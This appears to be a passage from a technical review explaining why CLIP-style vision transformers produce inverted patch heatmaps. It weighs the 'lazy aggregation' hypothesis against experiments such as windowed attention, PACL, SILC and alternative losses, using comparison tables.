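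None of this explains why the maps come out inverted rather than just bad. An output that training never corrected could be wrong in any direction. Yet all five of OpenAI's models that Li and colleagues tested came out negative. If each model's sign were random and independent, that would happen only one time in 32. The five models share a training recipe, so their signs aren't really independent, but something probably pushes the patches in a particular direction.

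### Lazy aggregation

Shi and colleagues propose a possible cause they call lazy aggregation. A training target for the whole image doesn't show the network where the object is. Attention lets any patch take in information from any other, and most pictures have more background patches than object patches. Shi and colleagues argue that the easiest way to lower the loss is then to spread the object's information into the background patches and build the image vector from those. In the photograph of the horse, the grass patches would come to carry information about the horse.

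The tests mainly used transformers trained for the study on ImageNet labels, without captions. Each patch's score in these tests is its cosine similarity with the class token.

The masking test used a ViT-B/16 and hid either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring patches of the input image. Hiding more than half of the patches, highest scores first, did not reduce accuracy and raised it by up to 1.2 points. Hiding the lowest-scoring patches cut accuracy by up to 60% when 70% of the image was hidden. Most of the object's patches had low scores, and most of the high-scoring patches were background.

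So the patches that most resemble the image vector contribute almost nothing through their own pixels, and their resemblance must come from content that attention brought in. This agrees with Lee and Choi's finding that a system can often work well when it keeps the patches that match a text worst. Shi and colleagues' masking experiment doesn't show that the network relies on background patches to store information, though. They masked the picture before the network processed it, and if the masked squares still went in as blank patches, their tokens could still hold information.

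Shi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 with identical settings and tracked Point-in-Box throughout to see when the problem appears. The transformer's score started at about 0.42 and ended at about 0.44, always below the ResNet's, while the transformer's classification accuracy climbed steadily. They conclude that object information moves into the background from the beginning of training.

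The flat curve could also be explained by chance, since a network that has learned nothing would score about 0.42 if the boxes covered about 42% of the pictures. In that case the curve only shows that the transformer never learned to put its best match on the object. The low scores of object patches in the masking test are better evidence of an actual reversal.

Shi and colleagues then changed the two factors they blame. To reduce the number of background patches, they trained a ViT-Base with patches of 28 by 28 pixels instead of 16 by 16, which lowered the background's share of the tokens by about 10%. To limit the spread of information, they replaced global attention in a ViT-Small with attention within windows of size 4.

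| Change | Point-in-Box | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | 44 | 62 |
| ViT-Base, 28-pixel patches | 52 | 55 |
| ViT-Small, global attention | 50.1 | 72.3 |
| ViT-Small, windows in layers 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 52.1 | 71.7 |
| ViT-Small, windows in all layers | 59.8 | 63.9 |

The patch-size test, which Shi and colleagues present as a test of coarse supervision, is weak because it changed only the patches and left the labels as coarse as before. Larger patches also make the task easier if a patch that partly covers the object counts as a hit. Even a randomly chosen patch would hit the object more often with 10% fewer background tokens, which could account for much of the 8-point gain.

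The window test is more convincing because it directly blocks the long-range mixing that the hypothesis depends on, and the gain grows with the number of restricted layers. Even with windows in every layer, the transformer still scored below the 68.4 of an ordinary ResNet classifier, and its classification accuracy fell by 8.4 points. Long-range attention evidently helps classification even though it blurs locations, so training would tend to preserve it.

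*Beyond Classification* (2026), a paper on medical images, supports the hypothesis with a simplified model that has one linear attention layer, an average over all patches and a linear classifier. The model assumes that object patches vary a lot between images while background patches are nearly constant. The paper argues that training on whole-image labels then easily reaches lazy aggregation and stays there. The assumption of a nearly constant background fits many medical scans but is less accurate for web photographs, where the background may be grass, water or a crowded street and is often related to the object. The model also differs from CLIP, which doesn't average its patches.

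There is less evidence for CLIP itself. Shi and colleagues report consistent trends in models trained on text, but their main CLIP result is a 10-point gain in Point-in-Box from selective pooling. Selective pooling also raised the score of DINO, which trains without labels or captions, from 44.5 to 69.7, so the problem seems general to transformers trained on whole-image targets. Neither result directly tests a text heatmap.

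Two studies of CLIP's class token also seem to disagree about the hypothesis, but their findings can both be true. *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* found that the class token doesn't attend directly to the patches where the target objects are, which fits lazy aggregation. Liu and colleagues' *TraceCLIP* found that the patches that contribute most to the class token's match with a text usually lie on the object. A global token in the sky may receive a large attention weight and still add little to the match with "horse", because the match also depends on the token's value vector. But if most of the match comes from the horse, the strong version of the hypothesis, in which the image vector gets its meaning from the background, doesn't describe CLIP well. The findings don't rule out a weaker version, in which some of the horse's content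 leaks into the grass patches.

### Classifiers that find objects from labels alone

Convolutional classifiers, which usually find the object after learning from one label per picture, are an obvious objection to blaming whole-image training.

An ordinary ResNet classifier averages its grid, so its loss, unlike CLIP's, depends on every cell's output and gives every cell the same correction. Hajimiri and colleagues see this as a defect, because for a picture of a bird it pushes the background towards "bird" as well. In a convolutional network, this push mostly fails. A grass cell gets its content largely from the surrounding grass, and similar grass also appears in pictures of cows and dogs, where the correction is towards a different label. Over many pictures, the corrections to grass should largely cancel, while those to bird cells add up. In a transformer, a grass patch can take in information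 from the bird through attention, so its output can shift towards "bird". This account is an inference, but it explains why averaging works in a convolutional network and fails in a transformer.

The examples below differ in whether the loss depends on each patch's final output and in how freely patches can exchange content. The measures aren't comparable between rows, so they show only whether each network finds the object.

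| Network | Loss depends on each patch's output | Mixing between patches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet classifier | yes | mostly local | Point-in-Box 68.4 |
| CLIP-type transformer that averages all patches | yes | global | VOC segmentation 13.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | no | mostly local until the pooling layer | mSC −27.88 on VOC |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | no | global | mSC −19.86 on VOC |

Only the network with both advantages finds objects reliably. That would explain why both of CLIP's designs highlight the background, although the ResNets have no global attention before their last layer. None of these studies trained a CLIP ResNet with plain average pooling, which would test this. If its maps highlighted the object, attention pooling would be the likely cause in the ResNets. If they still highlighted the background, the captions would be a more likely cause.

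### Can captions teach a patch what it shows?

Researchers disagree on whether captions contain enough information to locate anything. Zhou and colleagues argue that they do, because to match a picture with a sentence about a batter who is ready to swing while an umpire looks on, CLIP has to separate the picture into parts and connect each with the right words. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) argue in *LeVLJEPA* that captions describe pictures only coarsely, so the information that a picture and its caption share doesn't determine the fine visual structure.

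In *Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Patch Aligned Contrastive Learning*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) froze CLIP's image and text encoders and replaced only the final image projection with a small trainable network of two linear layers and a shortcut. They trained it on about 30 million image-text pairs without any outlines or boxes. The text included ordinary captions and short sentences built from the nouns in them.

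They changed how they score an image against a text. In the method below, $x_j$ is the new vector of patch $j$ and $t$ is the text vector.

1. Compute the match $s_j = x_j\cdot t$ for every patch.
2. Turn the matches into weights that add up to 1, $a_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_l e^{s_l}$.
3. Average the patch vectors with these weights, $\hat v = \sum_j a_j x_j$.
4. Use the cosine between $\hat v$ and $t$ as the score in CLIP's usual contrastive loss.

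PACL still trains by comparing one vector per image with one whole caption, but it builds that vector from patch outputs and gives more weight to patches that match the caption.

Before and after this training, they gave each VOC patch the category whose text it matched best and measured how often that was right. They also ran the usual segmentation tests. All figures are percentages.

| Test | CLIP | With PACL |
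|---|---|---|
| Correct patches on VOC, ViT-B/16 | 52.49 | 96.51 |
| Correct patches on VOC, ViT-L/14 | 27.91 | 95.33 |
| Segmentation mIoU on VOC, ViT-B/16 | 8.4 | 72.3 |
| Segmentation mIoU on PASCAL Context, ViT-B/16 | 2.3 | 50.1 |
| Segmentation mIoU on COCO-Stuff, ViT-B/16 | 2.6 | 38.8 |
| Segmentation mIoU on ADE20K, ViT-B/16 | 1.3 | 31.4 |

Training on whole images and captions is enough to teach patches to match the right words, at least when the image encoder already separates the parts of a picture. CLIP's encoder does this better than DINO's, according to a test by Mukhoti and colleagues that used the similarity between two final patch tokens to predict whether the patches belong to the same category. They also observed that plain CLIP mostly identifies the right categories in a picture but puts them in the wrong places.

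Because the encoder was frozen, the new network received the same final patch tokens that produce inverted maps in ordinary CLIP. Its success supports the earlier conclusion, from flipped maps and retrained projections, that these tokens still contain the object's location.

The method even worked with image and text encoders that had not been trained together. Mukhoti and colleagues connected DINO's image encoder to CLIP's text encoder and reached a VOC score of 64.8. CLIP's ViT-L/14 reached 71.7, slightly below the smaller ViT-B/16, although the larger model is better at classification.

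Localisation could improve without hurting classification. Across 12 classification datasets, PACL beat plain CLIP on 10 with ViT-B/16 and on 7 with ViT-L/14. Shi and colleagues' windows and large patches both lowered accuracy, but those changes weakened the encoder itself.

Some of the gain may come from the added network's flexibility, since it is nonlinear and CLIP's own projection is a single matrix. Some may also come from cutting the test pictures into overlapping patches at steps of 4 pixels, which gives finer maps. Mukhoti and colleagues didn't train a model from scratch with the new score, so it remains open whether whole-caption training with that score would produce good patches without CLIP's earlier training on 400 million pairs. They measured segmentation and not mSC, but a model that labels 96% of patches correctly can hardly be swapping objects and backgrounds in most pictures.

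### Local objectives that don't use the caption

Other researchers add a text-free training signal for parts of the picture. *SILC* (Naeem, Xian and colleagues, 2023) keeps CLIP's loss and adds self-distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher, a slowly changing copy whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher receives a large crop covering 40% to 100% of the picture's area. The student receives small crops covering 5% to 40% and is trained to predict the teacher's output for the large one.

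The paper compares its method with plain CLIP and plain SigLIP trained on the same web data. The method raised ImageNet accuracy without labelled examples from 74.1% to 75.3% with the CLIP loss and from 75.1% to 75.8% with the SigLIP loss. The paper also reports clear gains in segmentation from text prompts, and argues that the contrastive loss alone gives a network no incentive to learn good local features.

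The patches may end up more local because the student has to predict the whole scene from what a small crop shows. If the crop contains only grass and the horse is outside it, the student can't copy the horse's content from other patches. This benefit isn't obvious in advance, because predicting a scene with a horse from grass could also teach the student to encode "horse" in the grass patches. The added loss still uses one vector per crop, so it doesn't train each patch's output separately.

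*SigLIP 2* (2025) combines several such signals. It adds self-distillation and masked prediction for the last 20% of training. In masked prediction, the network predicts features for hidden patches, which gives individual patches their own training targets. The model is also trained with a text decoder that learns to write captions and to locate what a phrase refers to, which ties words to places more directly than CLIP's loss does. The paper attributes better localisation to the decoder and better features for dense tasks to the other two additions. Because the training recipe changes several things at once, its results can't show which change would correct an inverted map.

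*DeCLIP* divides the methods that need fewer resources to adapt a trained CLIP model into two groups. Some treat a whole image as a region, which loses detail. Others distil knowledge between image patches, which preserves more detail but, according to *DeCLIP*, still falls short on pixel-level segmentation.

Hajimiri and colleagues tested the simplest change, making the loss depend on the patch outputs. Just before the classifier, they added a step that mixes all the final tokens once more according to their similarity, so that the class token draws on every patch's final output. The step adds no parameters. They compared it with average pooling in models trained on ImageNet labels. For segmentation, they trained a small classifier on the frozen patch tokens.

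| Input to the classifier | ADE20K mIoU, Tiny | ImageNet accuracy, Tiny | ADE20K mIoU, Base | ImageNet accuracy, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 17.30 | 72.39 | 28.40 | 80.99 |
| Average of patches | 19.65 | 72.50 | 27.99 | 81.84 |
| Class token after extra mixing | 21.60 | 73.71 | 29.89 | 82.19 |

The extra mixing helped at both sizes, but it added only 1.5 points in the Base model, the size closest to ViT-B/16. If missing gradients were the whole problem, the gain should have been larger. The test may understate the effect on heatmaps, because a classifier trained on the patch tokens can use category information in any form, even with its sign reversed. A similarity map can't adapt in this way because it uses one fixed text vector.

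The same limit applies to Kuhn and colleagues' experiment, which tested whether the contrast with wrong captions causes the problem. They replaced the contrastive loss with one that trains each image vector to predict its own caption's vector and vice versa, without using wrong pairs. All models were ViT-B/16s trained on the same 92 million pairs.

| Loss | ADE20K mIoU | COCO-Stuff mIoU | ImageNet accuracy from prompts |
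|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's contrastive loss | 20.90 | 29.02 | 47.32 |
| SigLIP's loss | 19.24 | 28.88 | 50.78 |
| Prediction without wrong pairs | 23.15 | 31.10 | 42.45 |

The patches improved by about 2 points. The new model was also slightly less sensitive to backgrounds. When an object moved onto a background from a random other class, the model's accuracy fell by 17.21 points, compared with 18.67 with CLIP's loss and 18.09 with SigLIP's. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the patch result to the fact that contrastive training supervises only the pooled image vector. But their own loss also uses only the class token's vector, so this can't explain the difference between the models. The experiment suggests that the contrast with wrong captions plays a small part in the weakness, most of which remains without it.

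### The same kind of loss with different recipes

CLIP, MetaCLIP and EVA-CLIP all learned from whole images and whole texts, but they do not segment about equally well on Shi and colleagues' six benchmarks. So training on whole images and texts does not by itself determine how well patches match words. The table gives the average mIoU over the six benchmarks for the plain models and for versions that pool only selected patches.

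| Model | ViT-B/16, plain | ViT-B/16, selective pooling | ViT-L/14, plain | ViT-L/14, selective pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.3 | 22.6 | 5.5 | 22.5 |
| MetaCLIP | 11.4 | 22.2 | 9.2 | 23.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | 19.0 | 31.4 | 19.7 | 27.7 |

Among the plain large models, EVA-CLIP scores more than three times as high as CLIP, so the training procedure matters a great deal even when models learn only from whole images and captions. Better data selection doesn't explain the pattern, because MetaCLIP beats CLIP at the large size but loses to it at the smaller one. EVA-CLIP changes the training procedure in more than one way, and the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

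The large drop from CLIP's ViT-B/16 to its ViT-L/14 disappears under selective pooling. A bigger transformer can evidently learn patches that match words, but it doesn't when the loss doesn't require it. The lazy aggregation hypothesis would predict this, although a model with more layers also has more chances to mix information between patches before its output.

Segmentation scores depend heavily on the test procedure. For plain CLIP ViT-B/16 on VOC, Mukhoti and colleagues report 8.4 and Shi and colleagues report 49.0, so only differences within one paper mean much. The segmentation gap between CLIP and EVA-CLIP also doesn't show whether EVA-CLIP's heatmaps are less inverted.
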